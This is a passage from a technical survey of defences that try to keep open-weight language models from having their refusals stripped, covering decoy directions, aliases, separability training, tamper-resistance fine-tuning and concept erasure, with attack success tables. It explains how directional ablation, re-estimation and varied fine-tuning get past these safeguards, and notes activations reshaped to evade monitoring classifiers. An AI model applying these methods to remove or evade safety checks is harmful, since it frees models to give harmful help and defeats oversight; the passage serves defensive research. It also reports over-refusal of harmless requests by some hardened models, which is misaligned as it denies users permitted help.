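A bound of 1 guarantees nothing, because the overlap can never exceed 1. But if the developer keeps the whole budget in one direction, σ₂ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee against an attacker who deletes two directions. The developer has to choose between strong protection against a simple attack and weaker protection against a broader one.

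Adding more output vectors is also not enough to spread the strength across directions. If all the decoy neurons respond to the same quantity a, their outputs rise and fall together and behave as one direction. DDO can instead give each group of neurons a slightly different version of r to respond to. On Llama-3 8B, the two strongest decoy directions had strengths of 158.8 and 0.17 with one neuron per layer, and 82.6 and 5.6 with four neurons per layer that responded to different versions of r. The second pair still has a ratio of about 15 to 1, far from the even split in the table.

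The measured attack success rates only partly fit the theory. When the attacker deleted one direction, success rose from 10% with one version of r to 27% with four, as the theory predicts, but fell back to 14% with eight. When the attacker deleted 16 directions, success fell from 5% with one version to 2% with more, a difference small enough to be noise. Elsewhere in the same paper, the success rate with one version and 16 deleted directions is 39%, so it is unclear how well the basic defence withstands a broader deletion.

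The theorem's conditions are also stricter than what DDO enforces. DDO keeps the decoys perpendicular to one estimated direction per layer. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that cause refusal, and a decoy might overlap with some of them. The bound also applies only to a fixed C, but once the attacker deletes anything, the activations change and so does C. Muhamed and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee against repeated re-estimation. In their tests, re-estimation raised attack success to 65% on a version of DDO built to resist it.

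### DDO against the standard attack

The protection is strong against a single estimate of the refusal direction. The table gives percentages before and after hardening. In every case the attacker estimated the direction on the hardened model itself, so the results don't depend on an out-of-date estimate.

| Model | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 85.1 → 1.8 | 94.8 → 91.6 | 68.1 → 66.8 |
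| Yi-1.5 9B | 84.9 → 5.0 | 98.0 → 93.6 | 71.3 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7 → 8.0 | 94.8 → 100.0 | 76.6 → 76.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5 → 0.0 | 80.4 → 83.2 | 73.4 → 73.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3 → 0.0 | 94.0 → 92.0 | 60.1 → 60.1 |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0 → 2.0 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 70.3 → 70.3 |

Seven other models, with up to 24 billion parameters, had final rates between 1% and 8%. The low rates don't seem to result from the models producing broken text, at least on Llama-3, where a version of DDO with eight varied groups of neurons still scored 7.96 on MT-Bench after the attack. The model scored about the same with no defense and no attack.

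Hardening left the MT-Bench scores of Mistral and GLM-4 unchanged to the second decimal, which is surprising for a test where a model grades free-form replies. The apparent lack of side effects on those two models therefore needs confirming. On Mistral, hardening also cut the share of harmful requests that drew a stock refusal phrase from 58% to 18%, even without an attack. Yet the share of answers that the judges rated harmful also fell, from 40.6% to 5.7%, so the hardened model was presumably declining in other words or evading the question.

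Several trained defences did about as well as DDO on Llama-3 8B. Circuit breakers cut attack success to 1.1% and kept over-refusal low. LAT cut it to 6.8%, far below what Yu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues measured for LAT, but the LAT model in this comparison answered only 20.8% of harmless requests. DDO's main advantage on this model is therefore its lower cost. DDO lowered Llama-3's MT-Bench score from 7.89 to 7.38 and made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. Muhamed and colleagues corrected the over-refusal by projecting out a direction estimated from harmless requests the model had wrongly refused. The model then answered 99.2% of harmless requests, and attack success fell slightly further, to 1.0%.

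They also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version of DDO on Llama-3 8B | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1.8 |
| Neurons chosen at random | 15.3 |
| Decoy added to a neuron's old weights instead of replacing them | 16.5 |
| Without L_retain | 22.4 |
| Without L_first | 41.8 |
| Without L_confusion | 43.2 |
| Random perpendicular decoys, no optimisation | 72.3 |
| No defence | 85.1 |

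Random decoys hardly help, so a decoy has to dominate the difference that the attacker measures as well as being perpendicular to refusal. L_confusion has a large effect, but it trains the model against the same kind of attack that the table measures. Like ART, DDO gets its best score against the edit it trained on. Replacing a neuron's weights works better than adding to them on Llama-3, but it stops Gemma 2 from producing coherent text and almost eliminates Mistral's refusals, so a developer has to try both.

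### Random aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, describes AMRA, which also edits the finished model without fine-tuning it. For each layer that matters to refusal, AMRA finds the main directions in which the layer's output differs between harmful and harmless requests. It then edits the layer so that whatever it would have written along such a direction, it writes along a random vector, the alias. If W is the original output matrix, the rows of R are the chosen directions and the rows of A are their aliases, the new matrix is

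W′ = W + (A − R)ᵀ R W

A layer that would have written three units along a row of R now writes three times the matching row of A. This change would disrupt later layers, so AMRA adds a correction to every later matrix that takes input from the residual stream. The correction approximately restores the original activations before the matrix uses them.

AMRA's weakness is that each alias is a fixed vector once chosen. Harmful requests still produce it more than harmless ones do, so subtracting harmless activations from harmful ones again should reveal it, as it did with the linear edits that Muhamed and colleagues tried. Truong re-estimated the direction on the edited models and found some protection. Truong reports a refusal score, which is higher when the model leans more toward refusing, so the results are hard to compare with attack success rates. After the attack, Llama-3 8B scored 7.8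 with AMRA and 5.7 without. Gemma 2 9B scored −1.3 with AMRA and −16.0 without, compared with 7.1 before any attack, so the edited model still lost much of its tendency to refuse.

AMRA's side effects also differed between models. Llama-3's GSM8K score fell by about one point, while Gemma's fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Brugere and colleagues later found that AMRA left Qwen2.5 7B producing incoherent text about half the time. Truong tested only one attack and acknowledges that AMRA makes the refusal direction harder to find but does not strengthen refusal.

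### Making the two groups overlap

INSEP adds no false signal. It fine-tunes the model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction an attacker would estimate, while the model goes on treating them differently. For each request, let p be the component of the activation along the estimated direction r. The separability ratio at a layer is

d = (mean of p for harmful − mean of p for harmless)² / (variance of p for harmful + variance of p for harmless)

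If the harmful mean is 6, the harmless mean is 2 and both variances are 1, then d = 16/2 = 8. With means of 4.2 and 3.8 and the same variances, d falls to 0.08, and the two groups overlap almost completely. Multiplying every activation by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by a hundred and leaves d unchanged, so the model can't lower d just by shrinking its activations.

However, it can lower the ratio by spreading each group out. This makes individual requests harder to tell apart but leaves the group averages as far apart as before, so an attacker with enough requests could still recover the difference between the averages. The ratio is therefore an imperfect proxy for what the attacker computes.

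One training step works as follows:

1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and record their activations.
2. Find the axis along which the harmful requests lie farthest from the harmless average, relative to their spread. Select the 64 requests of each kind that are easiest to separate along it.
3. Estimate the refusal direction afresh from the selected requests and compute d at each of a chosen set of layers. Average d over the layers where it is largest, or over all of them.
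4. Compute three further losses that hold behaviour constant. They reward the model for repeating the original model's refusals of harmful requests, for repeating its answers to harmless ones, and for refusing even when the reply already starts with agreement.
5. Update a small set of added weights to reduce the weighted sum of all four terms. The original weights stay frozen.

The selection in the second step simulates the attacker by concentrating each update on the requests that are still easy to tell apart. There are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 requests from 128 in each group, but Brugere and colleagues show that the best choice is always a run of neighbours when the requests are sorted along the axis. That leaves 65 candidates per group and 65² = 4,225 pairs to compare, which takes less time than running the model once.

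On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP cut average harm after the standard attack from 0.80 to 0.05. Brugere and colleagues also tested versions that each lacked one of the four terms. Among the versions that still worked as chat models, removing the separability term did the most damage, and it increased harm under all but one of the weight-editing attacks. The version without the term that preserves harmless answers scored low on harm because it refused almost everything.

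### What carries refusal after INSEP?

If the model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, its activations must differ between the two in some way. Linear concept erasure methods such as LEACE and INLP would remove refusal as well. Brugere and colleagues conclude that refusal in a model trained with INSEP has to depend on structure that remains after the estimated direction is deleted.

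Suppose, for example, that half the harmful requests produce the activation (1, 1) and half produce (−1, −1), while the harmless ones are split evenly between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average to (0, 0), so subtracting the averages gives no direction, and the separability ratio is zero along every direction. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every harmful request and −1 for every harmless one. An MLP can approximate this product, so the model could use it to decide when to refuse.

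INSEP measures activations only at the last token of the request and only in chosen layers. The model might instead keep an ordinary linear signal at other tokens and bring it in later through attention, and an attacker who looked there could find it. Low separability at the measured locations doesn't show which of these possibilities has occurred.

Brugere and colleagues list other gaps. In most of their tests, the attacker's requests came from the same public collections as the training data, although the protection held in a test with a separate collection. They did not test attackers who optimise a direction on the defended model. Their method reduces separability along one direction at a time, and reducing it along several at once might work better if refusal is multi-dimensional.

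### Can a signal the model uses stay hidden?

A transformer picks its next token by taking the dot product of its final activation h with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely. Suppose a model reliably opens with a refusal on harmful requests and with help on harmless ones. If w_refuse and w_help are the vectors for the two openings, then

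(w_refuse − w_help) · h

is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. The two groups of final activations must therefore differ on average, whatever the defence has done in earlier layers. DDO's L_first even trains the model to keep this gap open. A model could postpone the difference by starting both kinds of reply in the same way, as extended refusals do with their neutral overview, but it would have to appear at some later token.

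An attacker who deletes this difference at the final layer might change only the opening words of the response, producing something like the friendly openings that came before refusals in the ReFAT-trained Llama-3. A defence could in principle leave only such superficial signals easy to find and base the decision to refuse on something much harder to locate.

Bailey and colleagues (2026), whose work Brugere and colleagues cite in support of INSEP, showed that a model's activations can be reshaped to evade classifiers that monitor them without changing its behaviour. This is encouraging for the defender, because the same behaviour does not require the same activations. But the information may still be present even when a detector finds no difference between two groups of activations. A developer who tests a hardened model with one kind of estimate learns how well the signal is hidden from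 that estimate, and an attacker can use another.

Cryptography can hide a message from someone who knows the method because the key stays secret, but an open-weight release has no equivalent of the key. AMRA's aliases are random, but they are part of the published weights, as are DDO's decoy neurons. An attacker might look for those neurons and switch them off. The corrupted estimate makes them harder to pick out, and the attempts that Muhamed and colleagues tested restored only part of the lost compliance. This suggests that the search is difficult with the methods they tested.

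For now, hiding the direction is best seen as a way to make the attack take more effort, which is roughly how the developers of DDO and INSEP describe their methods. The extra effort can still stop people who rely on a ready-made edit, but it matters less if one skilled attacker does the work and uploads the result for everyone else. A stronger defence would need some reason to think that no practical search can find where refusal has gone, and neither paper gives one. DDO's theorem covers one fixed set of measurements, and Brugere and colleagues expect that someone will eventually develop a weight edit based on a non-linear search for refusal.

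## Do defences against fine-tuning hold better?

Hiding the refusal direction may not help against an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful answers. To defend against this attack, developers try to make the model tamper-resistant by training it before release so that later harmful fine-tuning either fails or ruins it. In later tests, researchers got past most of these defences, sometimes without any fine-tuning, although the defences can look strong against the attack their developers had in mind.

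Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, surveyed 15 of these defences. By their definition, an attack succeeds only if the edited weights θ meet two conditions at once:

L_harm(θ) ≤ τ₁ and L_ord(θ) ≤ τ₂

L_harm is low when the model readily gives harmful answers, and L_ord is low when the model is still coherent and competent on ordinary tasks. The thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ set how low these values must be for the attacker to succeed. Anchoring defences, such as TAR and RepNoise, are designed to keep L_harm high while the attacker trains. Self-destruction defences, such as SEAM, are designed to make L_ord rise sharply as L_harm falls.

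### How TAR, RepNoise and SEAM work

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from 2024, rehearses the attack during training. After some initial safety training, each step goes as follows:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy briefly on harmful answers, using an attack drawn from a fixed set.
2. Measure whether the attacked copy favours the harmful answer or a refusal.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the attacked copy would favour the refusal more strongly.
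4. Adjust them as well to keep the model good at predicting ordinary text, with activations close to the original ones.

In the form that Kuo and colleagues used, the objective is

L = average over attacks of L_pref(attack(θ)) + λ · [CE(ordinary text) + ‖h − h₀‖²]

L_pref is low when the attacked copy favours refusal. CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability, and h and h₀ are the current and original activations. The coefficient λ sets how much ordinary behaviour counts. The aim is to find weights that make it hard for fine-tuning to recover harmful answers, but the rehearsals have to be short. Kuo and colleagues used 4 to 16 steps per rehearsal, while an attacker can run thousands.

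RepNoise, also from 2024, tries to leave fine-tuning nothing to work with. Its objective has the form

L = L_align − β · L_harm + α · R_noise

L_align is an ordinary loss that trains the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and subtracting L_harm makes harmful answers less probable. R_noise measures how far each layer's activations on harmful text are from random noise. The gradient for a weight matrix with input h is e·hᵀ, where e is the error signal from later layers. If h carries no information about the harmful text, the gradient is of little use for learning that text.

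A low R_noise is weaker evidence than it seems, because R_noise compares a whole batch of activations with a whole batch of noise. The batch can look random overall even if each harmful request still produces its own predictable vector, which later layers could learn to use.

SEAM, from 2025, sets a trap for the attacker. Let g_harm and g_ord be the gradients of the losses on harmful and ordinary text, which are the directions in which each loss rises fastest. SEAM minimises

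L = cos(g_harm, g_ord) − log CE(harmful answers) + λ · CE(refusals)

The first term reaches its minimum of −1 when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so any step towards harmful answers damages ordinary performance. The second term makes harmful answers unlikely, using a logarithm to limit its effect, as in ART. The third term preserves refusals.

A model with two weights could have a harmful-loss gradient g_harm = (2, 0) and an ordinary-loss gradient g_ord = (−1.5, 2), with a cosine of −0.6 between them. A step of (−0.2, 0), down the harmful gradient, lowers the harmful loss by about 0.4 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.3, as the defender intended. But a step of (−0.05, −0.2) lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and the ordinary loss by about 0.325. Unless the gradients are exactly opposed, some small step lowers both losses, so the trap works only on an attacker who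 ignores ordinary performance.

### Changing the fine-tuning attack

The RepNoise paper circulated in 2024 under the title *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*. Zloczower and colleagues point out that claims from that period usually rest on tests against one fixed fine-tuning recipe. They credit Qi and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, with showing that such tests establish little, because a safeguard that survived one fine-tuning run could fail after a small change to the order of the training examples, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the data.

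None of these changes requires understanding the defence. An attacker could make several of them accidentally by using different software from the developer's. A single successful test therefore shows only that one route to harmful behaviour is blocked.

Kuo and colleagues tested five defences by fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B on mostly harmless data with some harmful examples mixed in. The attack success rate was 76.6% for the undefended model, 50.4% with TAR, and between 56.8% and 75.8% with RepNoise, SEAM, Vaccine and Booster. TAR helped substantially, but the attack still succeeded about half the time, and at least one of the other defences made almost no difference.

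*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model's safety withstands fine-tuning and other tampering. According to *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), a Microsoft paper that proposes a different kind of defence, *TamperBench* found that fine-tuning attacks dominate and that existing defences weaken when the attack varies. *Fool's Gold* adds that the benchmark scores whether a model's safety survives, but not whether the harmful content it produces is true.

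### Longer fine-tuning

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning a defended model. They applied six defences to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Each of the 72 runs made three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, and the team measured the model at 21 points during the run. A judge model scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how useful the replies were for the harmful request, and 600 multiple-choice questions gave a rough measure of ability.

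Harmfulness was higher after fine-tuning than at release in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372. At the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference to the final harmfulness of Llama-3.1 8B, which was between 0.515 and 0.527 with a defence and 0.528 without one. In a Llama-2 7B model defended with Vaccine, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and the ability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537, so the attacker also ended up with a more capable model.

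Some attacks did reduce the model's ability. CTRAP is a defence meant to make a model's abilities collapse under harmful fine-tuning. On Zephyr 7B, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 despite CTRAP, while ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a real loss but far from a collapse. The loss was larger on Qwen3 8B with VAA, which puts extra weight on the safety examples that a model forgets most easily. Ability there fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about what random guessing would score on four-option questions, and harmfulness peaked at 0.363 before falling back to 0.241.

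VAA on Zephyr was the one clear success, with harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But that model started with an ability score of 0.425, against 0.664 for undefended Zephyr. Everyone who downloads it would get a less capable model, including people with no interest in harmful answers.

These runs each used only one random seed and the same harmful dataset, and some of the ability questions had also been used to choose the defence settings. The results are good evidence about anchoring and self-destruction in general, but only indirect evidence about TAR, RepNoise and SEAM, which were not among the six defences tested.

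The paper's two versions also make different claims. The first describes an adaptive attack that restores harmful behaviour while preserving ordinary ability, and reports that it defeats every defence tested. The reasoning is the same as in the two-weight example. Defences are designed to stop an attacker who cares only about harmfulness, but a real attacker also wants a working model. The current version, retitled *A Few Steps Further*, concludes only that most current defences delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it. It bases this on the 72 runs, in which the attack had no term for preserving ordinary ability. Russinovich cites the paper under its first title as one of two that break TAR and SEAM, and as showing that adaptive fine-tuning defeats tamper resistance "as a class", which is a broader claim than the 72 runs support.

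An obvious response is to rehearse stronger attacks during training, which *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does with a defence called PATCHER. As the attacker took more fine-tuning steps, PATCHER's lead over rival defences stayed about the same, which is more encouraging than the convergence on Llama-3.1. The paper also tests attackers who know about PATCHER and change their training settings, data or losses. General instruction data seem to interfere with its protection more than mathematics data do, possibly because they are more similar to the harmful examples. The paper suggests rehearsing against attackers with more varied learning rates and optimisers, which would address some of the variation that Qi and colleagues found important.

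### Refusal can move during training

Fine-tuning can also change where refusal sits in the activations. Russinovich cites *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) for the claim that adaptive fine-tuning reorganises the structure of refusal without removing it. The paper's experiment concerns a developer's defence, not an attacker's fine-tuning. Lan, Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with R2D2, which keeps a pool of harmful prompts, revises them during training to attack the current model, and trains the model to refuse them.

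At each stage, they tested the model with the same set of prompt attacks, prepared in advance, and then with new attacks prepared for that stage. The figures are percentages.

| Training step | Replayed attacks that succeeded | Fresh attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 250 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 66.4 |
| 500 | 25.0 | 61.3 | 22.8 |

At step 50 the model is perfectly robust but gives no helpful answer to any of 60 harmless prompts. By step 250 it looks like a reasonable compromise under replayed attacks, but fresh attacks succeed about twelve times as often. An evaluation that used only replayed attacks would have missed most of the weakness.

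Lan and colleagues also tracked the direction that best controlled refusal without much disturbing the model's output on safe prompts. It lay in layer 23 or 24 through step 100 of training, but in the first layer by step 250. The refusal structure stayed close to one-dimensional throughout, so training moved the controlling direction without adding independent backup directions. The amount of rotation did not predict robustness. Ordinary fine-tuning on chat data rotated the relevant directions by up to 53 degrees, compared with 43 for R2D2, but left the model much easier to attack.

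Deleting a small subspace around the new direction at step 500 made the model refuse more, whereas directional ablation normally makes a model refuse less. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.8% to 96.8%, and successful replayed attacks fell to zero. Evidently, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests can either promote or suppress refusal, depending on the model and the layer. Lan and colleagues studied one model with one run per method, so it's unclear how common this is.

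### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM are meant to defend a model against fine-tuning on harmful text. Kuo and colleagues tested whether they also defend against attacks that compute no gradients. They applied the defences to Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and to Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 2 billion. They then tried directional ablation and a second attack that supplied the opening words of a compliant answer without changing the weights.

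The requests came from three public collections, BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench, and a judge model classified each reply as harmful or not. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Requests | Defence | No attack | Supplied opening | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
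| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results as a rise in the share of harmful requests answered, from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, with the highest figure for SEAM on AdvBench. The starting figure doesn't fit every case, since the TAR model already answered 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack. Supplying an opening for the response did little on its own for the 8-billion-parameter models, although it raised the rate from 1% to 34% for a small Qwen model with SEAM. Ablation accounted for most of the increase, and it was more effective on larger models. Against SEAM on BeaverTails, it succeeded 38% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 41% at 3 billion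 and 73% at 8 billion.

Ablation did not trigger the damage that SEAM is designed to cause. The defended model scored 63.0% on MMLU before ablation and 61.5% after it, so the attacker was left with a model nearly as capable as before. This makes sense, because SEAM links damage to steps along the harmful gradient, and ablation changes the weights in a direction that has no particular relation to that gradient.

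TAR held up better, but its MMLU score was 47.4%, against 68.0% for the undefended model. A loss of 20 points is hard to accept in a model meant for general use. It also makes the low attack success rates harder to interpret, since a weaker model may fail to produce some harmful answers because it lacks the ability. Kuo and colleagues prefer another explanation. In their plots, TAR's activations separated harmful from harmless requests more clearly than SEAM's did, which they suggest helps the model keep refusing. That is plausible, but a two-dimensional plot of activations from one layer can't show that the separation caused the refusals.

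The TAR figures also vary within the paper. Ablation's success rate on HarmBench is 33% in the main comparison but 77% in a later table, for what is described as the same full search. On BeaverTails requests, the rate is 26% in the main comparison but 83% in the separate experiment that included fine-tuning and used a different judge. The warning from Qi and colleagues applies to attacks on defences as well as to the defences. Ablation worked much more consistently against SEAM, succeeding at least 73% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter model in every test.

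### Was the knowledge already there?

According to Kuo and colleagues, these failures occur because fine-tuning defences assume that an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour. If the model learned the relevant facts in pretraining, fine-tuning mainly removes refusals, and any other method that removes them will also work. Ablation is good evidence for this because it adds no knowledge, so whatever the edited model knows was already in the weights. Fine-tuning experiments are weaker evidence because the attacker's training examples contain harmful answers that the model might copy.

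But the judge in these tests only labelled replies harmful or not harmful. It did not check whether instructions were correct, and many requests in such general collections need no specialist knowledge. The results show that common harmful content could be elicited, but they are much weaker evidence that a model could give a working procedure in a field where few people have the expertise. Kuo and colleagues also trained TAR and SEAM on a general dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, so their experiment doesn't test using TAR to suppress a narrow body of technical knowledge.

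The assumption may not quite fit TAR either. Its objective measures only whether an attacked copy still favours refusal, which makes sense wherever the harmful knowledge came from. A simpler explanation is that TAR simulates only fine-tuning during training, so it doesn't prepare the model for deletions. ART partly tests this explanation, because it adds deletions to the simulated attacks and removes no knowledge. Adding ART to TAR lowered the success rate of ablation from 83% to 67% in the same experiment, and that of fine-tuning from 50.4% to 43.0%.

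So rehearsing a wider set of attacks helps, which supports the simpler explanation. But two in three attacks still succeeded against a model that had rehearsed that kind of edit. Both explanations are probably right. Gaps in the rehearsals determine which attack works best, and the weights still contain knowledge that any successful attack can recover.

### What the extra cost amounts to

The DDO and INSEP papers argue that a safeguard has value if it makes the attack take more effort. The strength of this argument depends on how much effort a defence adds, and there are few measurements of that.

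Zloczower and colleagues measured how much training an attack needs by counting the answer tokens the attacker trains on. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of tokens as for the undefended model. Some defences delayed the rise, but a typical attacker would hardly notice the delay. The team doesn't report total computing hours, and token counts leave out the work of collecting data and finding settings that work. The early measurements also come from a schedule planned for the full run, so they don't show how little training a quicker attack would need.

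Kuo and colleagues also counted the attempts ablation needed, and their full search tried 96 edited versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. Ten versions, chosen beforehand on separate requests, achieved 85% of the full search's success on average. Against SEAM, a single well-chosen edit reached 84% success on AdvBench. TAR was harder to break, with one edit reaching only 6% on BeaverTails and the full search 26%, so an attacker would have to keep many versions for a modest success rate.

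Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusal from a large undefended model costs less than five dollars, so a defence that multiplied the cost by a hundred would still leave it below $500. That might deter a curious user but not a funded group. The drawbacks for the developer are easier to see. TAR lowered MMLU by 20 points in one replication, VAA lowered Zephyr's ability score by about a third, and the developer has to run thousands of simulated attack steps before release.

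## Why is a capability harder to project out than a refusal?

The defences described so far leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and try to control whether the model uses it. A developer could instead try to delete the knowledge. One projection can remove refusal and leave MMLU scores almost unchanged, so perhaps another could remove the ability to give working instructions for a chemical weapon.

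### Two ways to use a projection

A projection-style edit uses a projection to change the weights, in one of two ways. The first is to delete a subspace. Suppose the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and W is a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. The edit replaces W with

W′ = (I − VVᵀ)W

Directional ablation is this edit with a single column in V. To use the edit on a capability, a developer would first have to find a subspace that the capability depends on.

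The second way is to confine an update to a subspace. The developer works out a change ΔW that would achieve the goal, usually by gradient descent, and applies only part of it:

W′ = W + Π(ΔW)

Here Π projects onto directions in which the weights can change with little effect on harmless tasks. The projection protects the rest of the model, and any removal of the capability has to come from ΔW.

Deleting a subspace can also remove harmless abilities. Confining an update can leave the capability in place, because the projection Π may discard most of the change the developer wanted.

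### INLP

Most of the theory about deleting subspaces comes from fairness research, where the aim was to stop a system from using an attribute such as gender when it classifies people. Linear concept erasure removes whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a concept. Such a classifier computes w·x + b from an activation x and uses the result to decide whether the concept is present.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which works in rounds:

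1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors x for which w·x = 0. This classifier is now useless.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until none does better than always guessing the most common class.

For a yes-or-no concept, each round of projection deletes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors to remove associations with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0% on the same projected vectors.

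Many of those rounds were probably unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection removing the direction between the two groups' averages blocks linear classifiers about as well as INLP. INLP's later rounds had much the same effect as deleting random directions.

The projection can also damage the wrong features, because it relies on a classifier to find the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the concept has its own features and they predict it perfectly. If other features correlate with the concept in the hardest examples, a classifier trained to separate the groups by the widest margin will use those features too. The projection then damages features that the developer wanted to keep, and later rounds cannot repair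 them. After enough rounds, INLP can destroy all the information in the activations.

This is a bad sign for removing a capability. A classifier trained to tell dangerous virology from ordinary text would rely partly on features that mark a text as biology, so a projection based on that classifier would damage harmless biology too. Including harmless biology texts among the negative examples would weaken the correlation between dangerous virology and biology in general, but would not remove it, because the two share subject matter.

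### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, that needs no trained classifier. It rests on a theorem about averages. Linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation, so an edit only has to make the averages equal. LEACE does this with the smallest possible change:

r(x) = x − B⁺PB(x − μ)

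where

- μ is the average activation,
- B is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and B⁺ reverses the rescaling,
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of BΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ is the covariance between the activations and the concept labels.

For a yes-or-no concept, the formula reduces to something close to directional ablation. Let d be the difference between the two averages and Σ the covariance of the activations, which must be invertible here. Then

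r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Directional ablation subtracts d · (dᵀx) / (dᵀd) from each activation x. Both edits move x along d, and both make the averages equal if the attacker has measured d exactly. They differ in how far they move each activation.

Suppose d = (1, 1), the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. If x is measured from its average, an ordinary projection subtracts (0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂)d, while LEACE subtracts (0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂)d. LEACE relies more on the second coordinate because the concept is easier to distinguish from other variation there. The average squared change is 2.5 for the ordinary projection and 1.6 for LEACE.

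The difference in dimensions removed can be much larger between LEACE and INLP. *LEACE* reports erasing 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT, an older language model with 768-dimensional activations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds and a linear classifier could still do better than guessing.

LEACE's exact guarantee applies to the distribution of activations used to compute μ, Σ and Σ_XZ. For any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, no linear predictor on the edited activations from that distribution has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. Among edits of the form Ax + b that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

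The convexity condition is important. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples usefully when the group averages are equal. Suppose nine in ten dangerous texts score 1, the tenth scores −9, and every harmless text scores 0. Both averages are zero, but a cut-off at 0.5 catches 90% of the dangerous texts with no false alarms. Training with a convex loss would not find this rule, because the loss penalises the error on the −9 text too heavily. Someone who searched for a cut-off directly could find it.

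The guarantee can also fail within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a dataset from which a linear classifier cannot recover gender overall, but can when restricted to nurses.

### Beyond linear classifiers

A language model can recover a concept that is hidden from linear classifiers, because its MLPs are non-linear, like the small network that recovered 85% of the gender labels after INLP. Even the final step, which chooses a token, can recover an erased concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows this with four clusters at the corners of a square, like the arrangement that could carry refusal after INSEP. The concept occupies two opposite corners, so linear classifiers can't predict it directly, but a classifier with four output classes can identify the corner, which reveals the concept. The paper also proves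 that, under certain assumptions, a classifier with only two outputs can't leak the concept in this way. That proof doesn't cover a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

Methods for blocking non-linear classifiers exist, but *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes earlier methods' guarantees as limited. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the activations, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in a form as hard to decode as an encrypted message.

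Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier edit removed. Attention can bring the information back from another token, or an MLP can recompute it from features that the edit left alone. *LEACE* therefore proposes concept scrubbing, which fits an eraser at the first layer, runs the edited activations through to the next layer, fits another eraser there, and repeats this to the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the original model would miss the changes that each one causes downstream. But scrubbing only guarantees that the concept can't be linearly predicted from each layer's input, so the layer can still use non-linear traces of it before the next eraser acts.

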